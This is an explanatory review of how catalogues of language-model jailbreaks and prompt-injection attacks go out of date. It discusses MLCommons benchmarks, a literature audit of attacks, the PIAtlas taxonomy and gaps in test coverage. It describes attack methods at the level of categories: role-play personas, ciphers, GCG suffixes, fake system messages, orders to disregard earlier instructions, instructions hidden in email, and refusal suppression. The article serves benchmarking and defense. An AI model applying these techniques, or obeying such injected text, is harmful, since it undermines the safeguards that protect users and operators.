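# How taxonomies of jailbreaks and defenses go out of date, and how to maintain them

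## What a catalogue of jailbreaks contains and what it is used for

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Companies that release one usually train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model produce what it was trained to refuse. Users of early chatbots traded jailbreaks on public websites. By 2023 researchers had begun to sort them into named categories, and companies and standards groups have since based tests, filters and audit records on those categories. Attackers keep changing their methods, so categories that fit one year's attacks can miss many of the next year's.

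### Basic terms

The related term "prompt injection" means text from an attacker that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line telling an AI assistant to forward the reader's email. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduces a jailbreak test from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that runs shared benchmarks. The paper treats jailbreaking as the special case of injection in which the user writes the text and aims it at the model's safety rules. A catalogue of jailbreaks leaves out the hidden line about email because that line breaks no safety rule and doesn't come from the user.

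A hazard is a possible harm, and an attack is the way somebody tries to cause it. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) insist on keeping the two apart in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. The same attack can be used to request weapons instructions or a neighbour's private data, and a person who wants weapons instructions can try many attacks.

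A detector is a classifier (a program that assigns labels) that flags jailbreak attempts before or after the model answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a specified judge counts as successful. The judge is usually another language model, because people can't read tens of thousands of replies. Two published rates may not be comparable if they use different judges or allow different numbers of tries. For example, if an attack works one time in ten and the tries are independent, an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with one try and about 65% of the time with ten. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists both inconsistencies among the common problems of safety testing.

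### The parts of a catalogue, and how one prompt gets filed

A taxonomy is a set of named categories with rules for placing items in them. A catalogue is a taxonomy plus the attacks filed under it. A catalogue has a scope, a principle for dividing attacks into categories, the categories, placement rules, labelled examples and, if anyone computes a summary score from it, weights.

A catalogue of jailbreaks first defines which attacks it covers. The MLCommons test of October 2025 covers only single prompts that a user types. This includes a prompt that asks a model to play a character who obeys no rules and then asks that character about chemical weapons. The same attack would be out of scope if the user built up the character over several messages, or if the text reached the model inside a document.

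A taxonomy splits its items by a single question, called its dividing principle. Goel and colleagues split attacks by how the attacker makes the prompt. Template-based attacks wrap the request in ready-made text. Encoding-based attacks rewrite it in a cipher, in odd characters or in a language that safety training covers poorly. Optimization-based attacks use a computer search to find wording that makes a harmful reply more likely. The role-play prompt is template-based. Within that group, it belongs to "scenario", a category for deceptive settings that shift the context in which the model answers. "Scenario" is a leaf, a category with no subcategories.

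The same prompt would fall into a different category if prompts were sorted by the cyberattack they request. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) built a set of 114,000 prompts by combining 125 harmful requests with 912 ways of wrapping them. Their 14 categories are types of cyberattack, such as phishing or malware. Six language models vote on the category of each bare request, and every wrapped version gets the same label, so role play doesn't affect a prompt's category.

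Placement rules determine how to classify a prompt that fits more than one category. For example, the user might also encode the weapons question, which makes the prompt both template-based and encoding-based. Goel and colleagues allow an attack to sit in several categories. Maple and colleagues, in the taxonomy that MLCommons published as a successor, require exactly one leaf for each prompt and put role play under "Overt Carriers". Several labels describe a prompt more fully, but the category counts then add up to more than the number of prompts, and a success rate for "encoding" partly reflects the effect of role play.

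The filed prompt becomes a labelled example. In the MLCommons design, it has one label for the attack and one for the hazard, and the hazard label comes from the original request. The examples matter at least as much as the written definitions, because developers train detectors on them and testers run them.

The last part is the weight, or how much each tactic counts toward the final score. MLCommons applies every tactic to every request and counts all the results equally. Role play's share of the score therefore depends on how many other tactics are in the catalogue, regardless of how often real attackers use role play.

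### Four uses

The most direct use of a catalogue is choosing test prompts. Testers can't try every possible wording, so they sample from the catalogue's categories. Maple and colleagues warn that widely publicised styles, such as role play, tend to dominate informal collections. A model tested on such a collection can look robust because its developer trained it against those well-known attacks. They also point out that when the attack set changes between two tests, a better score may come from the new set rather than a better model.

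Developers also use catalogues to build detectors. They can train a classifier on the labelled examples or write the category definitions into the instructions of a general-purpose model that screens prompts. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) presents a taxonomy designed for detection. It takes one of its classes, "privilege escalation", from a 2023 scheme and lists more specific tricks under it: claims of an administrator mode, claims that the model is already jailbroken, and capital letters that imitate a command. Such borrowing is normal and saves work, but a gap or confusion in an old scheme can end up in a new filter.

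Catalogues are also used for reporting test results. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, recommends that companies publish attack success rates by strategy family with every model release, and delay deployment if results worsen on the most important attack procedures. Figures by attack family help engineers decide what to fix. Other organisations report by hazard. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds within one attempt, which in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Customers can use these percentages to compare models, but the percentages alone don't show which kind of attack succeeded.

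The fourth use is supporting claims to auditors. A company that wants to say it has tested against the known kinds of jailbreak needs a list of them. Goel and colleagues list the records an auditor should receive, including the version of the benchmark, the judge's configuration, a log of prompts and responses, and a table of results by hazard. They tie these records to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Maple and colleagues argue that without a formal taxonomy an outside auditor can't verify that a test represents the range of possible attacks. Their point seems right, though they have a taxonomy to promote. But a claim of full coverage only means coverage of the catalogue, so an auditor who checks the records against an old catalogue will find no gaps, even if newer kinds of jailbreak were never tested.

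### The resilience gap

MLCommons' headline measure shows how a catalogue turns into a number. The testers start with 1,200 plain requests across 12 hazards, send each one to the model, and have a judge mark every reply as violating or non-violating. Then they rewrite every request with every tactic, send the rewritten versions and use the same judge again. The safe rate is the share of replies that the judge marks as non-violating, and the rest is subtraction:

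resilience gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack

A model that gives safe replies 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

Goel and colleagues ran this on 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, or 19.81 points before rounding, and every model's score fell. On a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, 29 models dropped one grade, six dropped two and four kept their grade. The safe rate fell by between 15 and 26 points for eleven of the twelve hazards. It fell by only 6.41 points for sexual content, where the models had done worst to begin with.

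The reliability of the 19.81 figure depends a good deal on the judge's accuracy. Goel and colleagues tested the judge on 921 items with known answers, after applying the attack tactics to them. It missed 17.1% of the violating replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. The 29.7% rate can't hold for plain requests, because a judge with those error rates would flag at least 29.7% of any model's replies, and this one flagged only about 20%. So the judge probably makes more false alarms on replies to attacks. If both error rates apply there, the true share of violating replies under attack is about 19%, compared with the 40% the judge flagged, and the judge's errors could explain much of the gap. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and Goel and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, though they do say the judge isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark. Maple and colleagues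 later chose not to publish new scores because nobody had yet measured the judge's reliability for each attack.

The choice of tactics also matters. All but one cut at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points, but the weakest had almost no effect overall, and Goel and colleagues note that including weak tactics makes the measured drop smaller. As a hypothetical example, if a catalogue holds one tactic that lowers a model's safe rate by 40 points and another that has no effect, the average drop is 20 points. Adding two more ineffective tactics reduces the average to 10, although the model is just as vulnerable to the first tactic.

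These were open-weight models from 2025, and they are a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compared four frontier models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 could be jailbroken for less than $300, but the test did not break the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Measuring cost avoids the dilution problem, because an attacker needs only the cheapest method that works, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know which families of attack still get through.

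### The schemes of 2023

Later catalogues borrow heavily from three papers of 2023. In one of them, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu and colleagues (2023) sorted jailbreak prompts into ten patterns, grouped into three types. "Pretending" changes the setting of the conversation, as role play does. "Attention shifting" turns the request into some other task, such as working out what a piece of code would print. "Privilege escalation" claims a special mode or authority. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Liu and colleagues took 78 prompts from a public website and tried them on ChatGPT with 40 forbidden questions. The types overlapped. Only 6.41% of the prompts used attention shifting and 17.96% privilege escalation, and a substantial portion of both also used pretending. When *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) sorted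 these patterns into a newer scheme, character role play fit neatly into a "persona" class, while attention shifting was spread over several classes.

*Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions and its training to refuse. The attacker writes a prompt that leads the model to comply instead of refusing. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs when the model's first round of training teaches it abilities that the much smaller safety training never covered, so a request in an unusual form can get past the safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) later added a third failure, lack of robustness to small changes in the input,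 and a "mixed" category for attacks that combine failures.

The third scheme came out of a public contest in tricking language models. In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff and colleagues (2023) listed every technique they could find in the literature, removed near-duplicates and added new ones from the contestants' prompts, ending up with 29 techniques. To clean up the vocabulary, they also renamed two different attacks that earlier papers had called "direct instruction attack" and "direct injection attack".

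### Four ways of going out of date

A catalogue can be out of date in at least four ways, which can occur separately and need different measurements.

A catalogue may lack a category for a method that attackers have newly invented. To measure this gap, a maintainer collects recent attacks and calculates the share that fits no existing category. If the catalogue has a broad "other" category, the share will be too low, because attacks that fit nowhere else will be counted there.

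The boundaries between categories may blur as attackers combine methods, or vary them until two categories fit equally well. To test for this, the maintainer has several people label the same prompts independently and calculates how often they choose the same category, correcting for chance. Some taxonomies had overlapping categories from the start, so a single low agreement score doesn't prove that a taxonomy has aged, and the maintainer needs the same measurement at two dates.

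Every attack in a category may stop working on current models because developers have trained against it, even if the category's definition is clear and its labels are correct. Checking for this requires rerunning the prompts on new models, with the same judge and number of tries, and calculating the success rate for each category. Detectors have a related problem called concept drift, in which the data a classifier receives, or the correct labels for that data, change over time.

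Finally, the weights may no longer match actual use. This is the hardest fault to measure, because the evidence is outside the catalogue, in logs and incident reports of what attackers send. Goel and colleagues want a set of tactics that represents how people attack systems in practice, but equal weighting doesn't account for how often attackers use each tactic. Weights could also be based on factors other than frequency. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. A rare jailbreak that opens up weapons advice would then count for more than a common one that produces rude jokes. Repairing the other faults can also distort the weights. If a maintainer adds a category for every new attack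 and keeps weighting all categories equally, each addition shrinks the share of every older category, including those attackers still use most.

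## New attacks that old categories do not cover

A maintainer needs a large, dated collection of attacks to find out how often attackers invent something that a catalogue lacks. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, built one from the academic literature. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* sorts the attacks in 932 papers from early 2023 to April 2026, then checks which kinds the best-known public tests include. The collection covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, data theft, and attacks that slow a model down or run up its owner's bill, but not attacks on a model's training.

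### From papers to a grid

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and listed every specific attack in it. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 papers. The other 69 papers had none in scope. The team then merged duplicates and aliases, leaving 2,521 distinct attacks.

They filed these under a taxonomy of 507 leaves they had designed. Name matching placed fewer than 5% of the attacks, and Gemini chose a leaf for the rest from their descriptions. At least one attack was placed in each of 401 leaves. The other 106 are placeholders for attacks that no paper in the collection mentions, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation.

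Each leaf also belongs to one cell of a grid. The four rows are the attacker's targets, which Iyer and colleagues adapted from STRIDE, a checklist of threats in software security. The six columns are techniques, each matched to the defense it gets around. An attack's row depends on what the attacker gains, and its column depends on which defense would have stopped it if that defense were perfect. Role play that gets weapons advice from a model goes in the safety bypass row and the persuasion column, because perfect training against social manipulation would have stopped it. The same request written in a cipher goes in the obfuscation column.

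A search method belongs in the same category as the text it produces. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an optimization-based attack, searches for a string of characters to add to a request. The string gets past input filters, so GCG belongs under safety bypass and obfuscation.

Another rule separates the top two rows. An attack counts as safety bypass if it succeeds once the model writes something harmful, such as the code for malware, and as system and tool hijacking if the model has to do something, such as run the code.

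This table gives the number of leaves in each cell. The letters mark the cells that Iyer and colleagues credit to three public tests: HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A).

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
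| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

"Instructional" attacks exploit how a model ranks competing instructions. "Cross-modal" attacks use images, sound or video. "Indirect injection" hides instructions in outside data, and "model internals" covers interference with the model's workings.

The table has no leaves for information exfiltration by indirect injection, and Iyer and colleagues call it absent from the literature, yet they credit two tests with covering it. One of them, InjecAgent, has 544 cases of data theft by this route. The mismatch probably arises because these attacks fit two rows. A hidden line that tells an assistant to forward somebody's email makes the model act, which suggests hijacking, but the attacker is after the data, which suggests exfiltration. The rule about writing and doing doesn't determine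 which row to use. The team probably put the leaves for such attacks under hijacking but filed the tests by the attacker's goal.

### How reliable the labels are

Two experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's choices, and the team reports that 92% were correct. Only two of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong main branch of the taxonomy. But one expert accepted 92% of the choices and the other 72%, mostly because the stricter one wanted a more specific leaf. When both labelled the same 115 attacks independently, they chose the same leaf 70% of the time and the same cell 86% of the time (0.70 and 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement).

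The team also gave the 200 attacks to another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with Gemini on the row for 94.5% of them, on the cell for 80.5% and on the leaf for 63%. The figures for the four targets are therefore fairly reliable, but those for single leaves are much less so. Agreement was weakest on information disclosure, where the experts put 6 of the 15 sampled attacks in different cells.

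### How much is new

Gemini also recorded whether each paper presented an attack as its own invention. Iyer and colleagues corrected the false claims they found and calculated the share of mentions that were of new attacks.

| Half-year | Papers | Mentions | Claimed as new | Share new | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 |
| Late 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
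| Early 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| Early 2026 (to April 10) | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The last column comes from dividing Iyer and colleagues' figures. They describe the share as settling at about 18% after late 2023, which is close to the average for the whole period, but the half-yearly figures look more like a fall to 14.7% followed by a slow rise to 20.4%.

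They also seem wrong to interpret the 18% as the share of newly reported attacks that extend the taxonomy. It is a share of mentions, and a mention is any attack that a paper names, including old ones it only cites. If authors cite more earlier work, the share falls even when they invent as many attacks as before. Papers from late 2023 named 6.0 attacks each on average and papers from late 2024 named 8.1, and this increase accounts for about half of the fall in the share between those dates. The number of new attacks per paper has barely changed since early 2024.

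The share is much higher when counting distinct attacks instead of mentions. Of the 2,521 attacks, 1,133 (45%) were invented in a paper in the collection, as far as Iyer and colleagues could verify. They treat this as an upper limit because they could not detect a false claim of invention unless another paper contradicted it.

Maintainers care most about attacks that fit no existing category, and the team found almost none. Only 161 attacks (6.4%) did not match a leaf. The team reviewed these by hand and found umbrella terms, attacks outside the scope and a few borderline cases, but no type that needed a new category.

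This is weak evidence that categories last. Iyer and colleagues knew the literature up to 2026 when they designed the leaves, and they told Gemini to pick the closest leaf unless none captured how the attack worked. A fair test would freeze a taxonomy at the end of 2024 and classify the attacks of 2025 and 2026 under it. Iyer and colleagues didn't run that test, but they released their records with dates, so somebody else could.

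Their figures show a change in what attackers aim at. Safety bypass fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while system and tool hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. The number of attacks grew for all four targets, so researchers haven't lost interest in jailbreaks. The shift is also larger than the disagreement between the two models, since one chose safety bypass and the other chose hijacking for only 3% of the sample. A catalogue that covered only safety bypass would have left out 8% of the distinct attacks published in late 2023 and 26% of those published in early 2026, even if its maintainers had kept every category up to date.

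### Catch-all leaves and multiple names

Broad leaves help explain why so few attacks failed to fit. Sixty leaves hold ten or more distinct techniques each. The largest, for altered images that make a model misbehave, holds 126. Papers claimed 40 of those as new, but anyone watching only the list of categories would have missed them because the list did not change.

The six leaves with the most new attacks hold 361 techniques, of which 179 were new. Those 179 make up about 16% of all the new attacks, in just over 1% of the leaves. Iyer and colleagues suggest dividing the image leaf into four, according to whether the attacker uses gradients (a mathematical guide to which pixels to change), an image-generating model, a visible patch or written words. A burst of new attacks of one kind would then show up in the counts, but not in the grid, because all four new leaves would stay in the same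 cell.

Variation in names can cause the opposite error, making an old attack look new. The attack GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN under 11 names in 259 papers. Someone who counted names would take GCG for 29 attacks and might report 28 of them as new. One attack that failed to match a leaf, "twinbreak", was already in the taxonomy as an alias for another entry.

Merging names can also go too far. The team had to write a rule against merging GCG into the general label "gradient-based". They also listed GCG separately from "adversarial suffix", the string it produces. That is reasonable, but a team that combined the two would get a lower total from the same papers.

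### What the public tests cover

HarmBench tests 18 attack methods, all aimed at safety bypass, on 510 kinds of harmful request. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) test whether instructions hidden in outside data can take over an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), or 4 if we exclude the two that HarmBench covers only partly. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover no additional cells.

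Of the three main tests, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover exactly the same two cells and HarmBench shares none with them, although Iyer and colleagues say that the three never share a cell. Their table also lists both InjecAgent and AgentDojo as covering hijacking and exfiltration, yet they suggest that the gap may be widening because no benchmark covers these growing categories.

Coverage is much higher, about 81%, if each cell is weighted by its number of leaves. The six covered cells hold 78, 108, 125, 53, 45 and 0 leaves, or 409 of the 507. Most published attack types are jailbreaks, and HarmBench tests jailbreaks.

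The 25% is the share of target-technique combinations with at least one of these tests. A cell with one leaf counts as much as a cell with 125, and the percentage depends on how finely the grid is divided. If the six technique columns were merged into one, the same tests would cover three of the four targets, or 75%.

The 81% is the share of known attack types that have a tested neighbour in the same cell. The share that has itself been tested is much smaller. Even if each of HarmBench's 18 methods had its own leaf, they would account for only 5% of the 364 leaves in its four cells. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25%, which gives every cell equal weight, arguing that leaf counts reflect what researchers like to study. That is a fair objection to the 81%, but neither figure measures danger.

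Redrawing the columns wouldn't fill the bottom row, and none of the six tests covers service disruption. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that makes reasoning models generate 46 times as much text while still answering correctly. A judge that checks replies for harmful content would mark all of those answers as safe. A test for this kind of attack has to record the length, delay and cost of each reply, and none of the six does.

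They also found no coverage of attacks on model internals. One published attack of this kind, which suppresses words of refusal as the model generates its answer, succeeded on 96% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG. The missing coverage matters for jailbreaks in particular because anyone can interfere with the internals of an open-weight model.

The empty row partly reflects which tests Iyer and colleagues chose. *BenchOverflow* (2026) measures how much text ordinary-looking prompts can make a model produce. The team cites it as evidence of an attack but doesn't count it as a test. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) is another benchmark for the same problem. For exfiltration, *Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests 14 categories of attack that extract an application's hidden instructions. All three papers came out before the team finished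 collecting papers in April 2026. Including them would probably raise the total to at least eight cells, or a third of the grid. So the claim that nobody has a standard test for service disruption is too strong, although none of the six benchmarks in the audit tests for it.

An empty cell is not always a fault in a catalogue of jailbreaks, either. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers only single text prompts, like the 2025 test, and openly excludes images, agents and the extraction of hidden instructions, so users can see what it leaves out. It would fill only cells of the grid that HarmBench already reaches. A good score on it does not show resistance to the hijacking attacks that make up a growing share of the literature.

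### What the paper counts can support

The 932 papers came from the *LLM Security Database* run by Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing the security of AI systems and which OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo's staff review each paper before adding it, and the site warns that recent papers may be missing. The database now lists 985 entries, at most 53 more than in April. Anyone who used it to count attacks from mid-2026 would see a drop caused by the pace of review.

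Iyer and colleagues compared the collection with an independent survey of attacks on AI agents. The collection included only 8 of the 26 relevant papers that the survey cites. They say that all the techniques from the missing 18 still appear in the taxonomy, because other papers in the collection cite them. This suggests that the taxonomy covers established attacks well, but it could still miss attacks that nobody has cited yet, which are the most likely to need a new category.

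They also argue that any bias in the database would strengthen their case, because it would favour well-studied areas and make the neglected ones look larger than they are. That may be true of the gaps in the grid, but the argument doesn't apply to the trend over time. Promptfoo's customers are businesses that deploy AI applications, so its staff may have taken a growing interest in attacks on agents. The rise in hijacking from 5% to 16% could partly reflect that interest rather than a change in the attacks themselves, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much.

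Gemini also introduces a smaller error when it extracts attacks from papers. An expert checked 13 papers by hand and found that all 76 attacks Gemini had extracted were real, but that it had missed nine others. All nine were lesser-known, and some appeared in the same paragraph as famous attacks that it did extract. Such omissions would make new attacks look rarer than they are, but the effect is probably modest, because all nine came from earlier work and a paper usually describes its own new attack at length.

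The growth in numbers needs the most caution. Claimed inventions rose from 68 in late 2023 to 357 in early 2026, but the number of papers also rose, from 42 to 259. Publishing has grown in every field. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, which hosts all 932 papers, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because AI tools make papers quicker to produce. The number of attack papers grew faster than that, so general growth doesn't explain the whole increase. But researchers also have a reason to give small variations new names, because a new attack is easier to publish than an old one.

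None of these figures measures what attackers do. An attack described in one paper counts once, whether thousands of people use it every day or it has only run in a laboratory. Iyer and colleagues call service disruption "arguably extremely high-stakes", but they base this on what the attacks can do in experiments and give no count of incidents.

### Later audits

No later study has repeated the audit on the same grid, but several from 2026 have examined how much of the field public tests cover. *SoK: PIAtlas* found in October that common agent benchmarks use only two to four of its six classes of prompt injection, and that contestants who could adapt to a defense favored classes the benchmarks rarely include. This supports the view that public tests are narrow, though the paper's categories differ from the audit's.

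*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) also reports that earlier benchmarks omit or barely cover three of the four areas where it tests agents. The paper introduces a new benchmark for those areas, so one would expect it to report such a gap.

Reviews of the newer tests are more favourable. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) examines 11 benchmarks and finds that they now cover agents' memory, groups of agents and attacks that unfold over many steps. It still calls the coverage fragmented, because each benchmark tests its own set of threats and defines success in its own way. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026) finds 44 works on testing the security of multi-agent systems and describes their coverage of attacks and defenses as broad. The six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited are all older and include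 none of this work, so the 25% probably understates what testers could use by late 2026.

Some developers have begun to publish how much their own tests cover. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares its test with two threat lists from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The test has at least one attack in 11 of the 25 categories and partly covers three more. According to the paper, an attack in a category shows only that the test includes that category, and other variants may be missing. The 11 of 25 can't be compared with the 6 of 24 because the categories are different. But if the developers report the same count for each new version, readers can see whether the test is keeping up with the lists.

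## How the choice of dividing principle affects how long a taxonomy lasts

A new attack can require a new category in one taxonomy but not in another. Suppose an attacker takes an old role-play prompt and hides it in a calendar invitation for an AI assistant to read. A taxonomy that sorts attacks by how they reach the model may need a new category for calendars, while one that sorts them by what the attacker wants does not.

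### What breaks each principle

Sorting by surface wording puts prompts with similar phrases together. This takes little work because a program can do it, but paraphrasing a prompt can move it out of its category. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis compare 44 published schemes for jailbreaks and prompt injection. One of them, the 2024 scheme Tensor Trust, came from an online game. Its 16 attack strategies come from topic modeling, a method that groups texts by shared vocabulary. In one strategy, the attacker has the model play a sentient door. A prompt that has the model play a vending machine instead uses the same trick but doesn't match that strategy's vocabulary.

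Other schemes sort attacks by how the attacker found the text, whether by hand, with gradients, or by having another model write it. A new search method breaks such a scheme even if its output looks like older attacks, and a defender who sees only the prompt often can't tell which method the attacker used. The first MLCommons test sorted some attacks by search method and others by the text itself. "Optimization-based" describes how the attacker finds the text, while "template-based" and "encoding-based" describe the text, so a template found by computer search fits two families.

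Sorting attacks by delivery channel helps a company decide which inputs to guard, but any new product feature can add a channel. Recent examples are descriptions of the tools an agent connects to, an agent's saved memory, and messages between agents. Damianakis and Psounis regard all three as new channels for familiar kinds of text.

A taxonomy that sorts attacks by goal goes out of date when attackers find something new to steal or damage. Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 scheme lists two goals, hijacking an application and leaking its instructions, so it has no category for an attack that runs up the owner's bill. New goals are probably rarer than new channels, but goal categories are coarse. Maple and colleagues object that a label such as "policy evasion" groups ciphers with deliberate typos, so a developer can't tell which defense failed.

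A taxonomy can also sort attacks by the cause of the model's failure. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng, 2026) sorts 43 jailbreak methods by the four weaknesses they exploit. Two of these come from training. The training data cover some kinds of input poorly, and the model picks up human patterns of behaviour that an attacker can exploit. The other two arise while the model runs. Long or distracting text draws the model's attention away from the harmful part of a request, and because the model writes one word after another, it tends to continue an answer it has already begun. Zhou and colleagues argue that a taxonomy of causes helps defenders anticipate attacks, whereas a list of methods only helps them react.

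A change in how models work could make this kind of taxonomy out of date. Zhou and colleagues leave out attacks that use images, because those exploit components that text-only models lack. If developers built a model that revised a whole draft instead of writing word by word, it might no longer tend to continue a harmful opening, and the category for attacks that exploit this tendency would then be empty.

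The last principle is construction, meaning the tricks that make up the text, whatever its exact words. The sentient door and the vending machine have the same construction. New wordings, search methods, channels and goals can leave an attack's construction unchanged. A taxonomy based on construction fails if an attack doesn't work through readable text, as with noise added to an image, or if attackers find a kind of trick its designers overlooked.

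### Six classes from six decisions

Damianakis and Psounis organized their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, by how attacks are constructed. They started from a simplified account of six decisions that a model makes about a text: what it means, who it comes from, how any instruction in it ranks against those the model already has, whether there is a good reason to comply, whether the request suits the situation, and what form the answer should take. They held the attacker's request fixed and asked which part of the text an attacker could change to influence each decision. Each of the six parts became a class, and the classes divide further into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

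| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Share in benchmarks | Share against live defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An order to disregard earlier instructions | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Text laid out like a system message | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | A cipher or a foreign language | 5% | 69% |
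| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim to be the user's boss | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A fictional world or an assigned role | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A ban on refusing | 8% | 12% |

The percentages are shares of attack templates (attack texts with the specific request taken out). They add up to more than 100% because one template can belong to several classes. An annotator labels the shortest piece of text that changes one of the six parts, so an attack made of several pieces can get several labels. Annotators decide close cases with short rules. For example, a false claim of authority counts as structural spoofing if it uses a fake system tag and as social engineering if it is written in ordinary prose.

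Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 templates and had to quote the words that justified each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two assigned exactly the same classes to 87.3% of the 300 templates, but exactly the same techniques to only 56%. The class percentages are therefore much more reliable than any figure for a single technique. Damianakis, the only human annotator, was one of the taxonomy's two designers, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would draw the same boundaries.

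PIAtlas covers prompt injection, so Damianakis and Psounis left out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, which give the attacker no application or user instructions to override. They kept tricks from jailbreak research that also appear in injections, such as personas. The table's percentages for the six classes describe only injections and may be quite different for jailbreaks.

### Benchmarks use fewer classes than attackers do

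The benchmark column covers 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis counted a class only if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. By that measure, common agent benchmarks use two to four of the six classes. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench use two, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn use four. None of these benchmarks contains scenario framing, so a defense can do well on all of them without being tested against role play.

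The last column comes from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. The assistant had working defenses, including classifiers and a language model judge, and contestants could revise failed attacks. In a sample of 4,000 of their templates, 69% used obfuscation, compared with 5% in the benchmarks. Correcting for the labelling errors that Damianakis found lowers the 69% to 63%, which still leaves a gap of about 59 points.

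The 5% figure depends heavily on Agent Security Bench, which supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates. Essentially none of those 2,000 use obfuscation, and without them the share is about 9%. The contest tested only one kind of application, and only 1.4% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. The 69% figure therefore measures what people try when a defense stops them, and doesn't show that obfuscation works.

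The pattern differs again outside the contest, where Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in one of 13 publicly disclosed incidents, or two if variants count. Many of the others delivered a plain instruction in a clever way, such as in a comment that the model could read but human reviewers couldn't see. PIAtlas treats such hiding as delivery, which it leaves out. So part of the reason new channels don't break PIAtlas is that it omits what was new about many real attacks. A maintainer who adopts it would need a separate list of channels, and that list would still go out of date.

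### One label or several

The MLCommons taxonomy of February 2026, version 0.7, also sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, but Maple and colleagues assign each prompt to exactly one leaf. The taxonomy has four branches. "Perturbation" changes the surface form of a request but keeps its meaning, as typos and paraphrases do. "Encoding Abuse" hides the request in a code, in invisible characters or in a rigid data format. "Overt Carriers" are open attempts to override the rules, including personas. "Composition & Ordering" covers attacks that depend on arrangement, such as a request split into fragments that the model has to reassemble.

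Maple and colleagues set six requirements for a taxonomy that has to support a benchmark:

1. It covers only manipulation of a single prompt, so that a failure can't come from poisoned training data or a badly configured tool.
2. Its top level sorts attacks by mechanism, and not by the harm they cause.
3. Each prompt belongs to exactly one leaf.
4. Each category divides into subcategories by a single criterion.
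5. Each category contains prompts that a tester can actually run.
6. The categories together cover the major families of attack.

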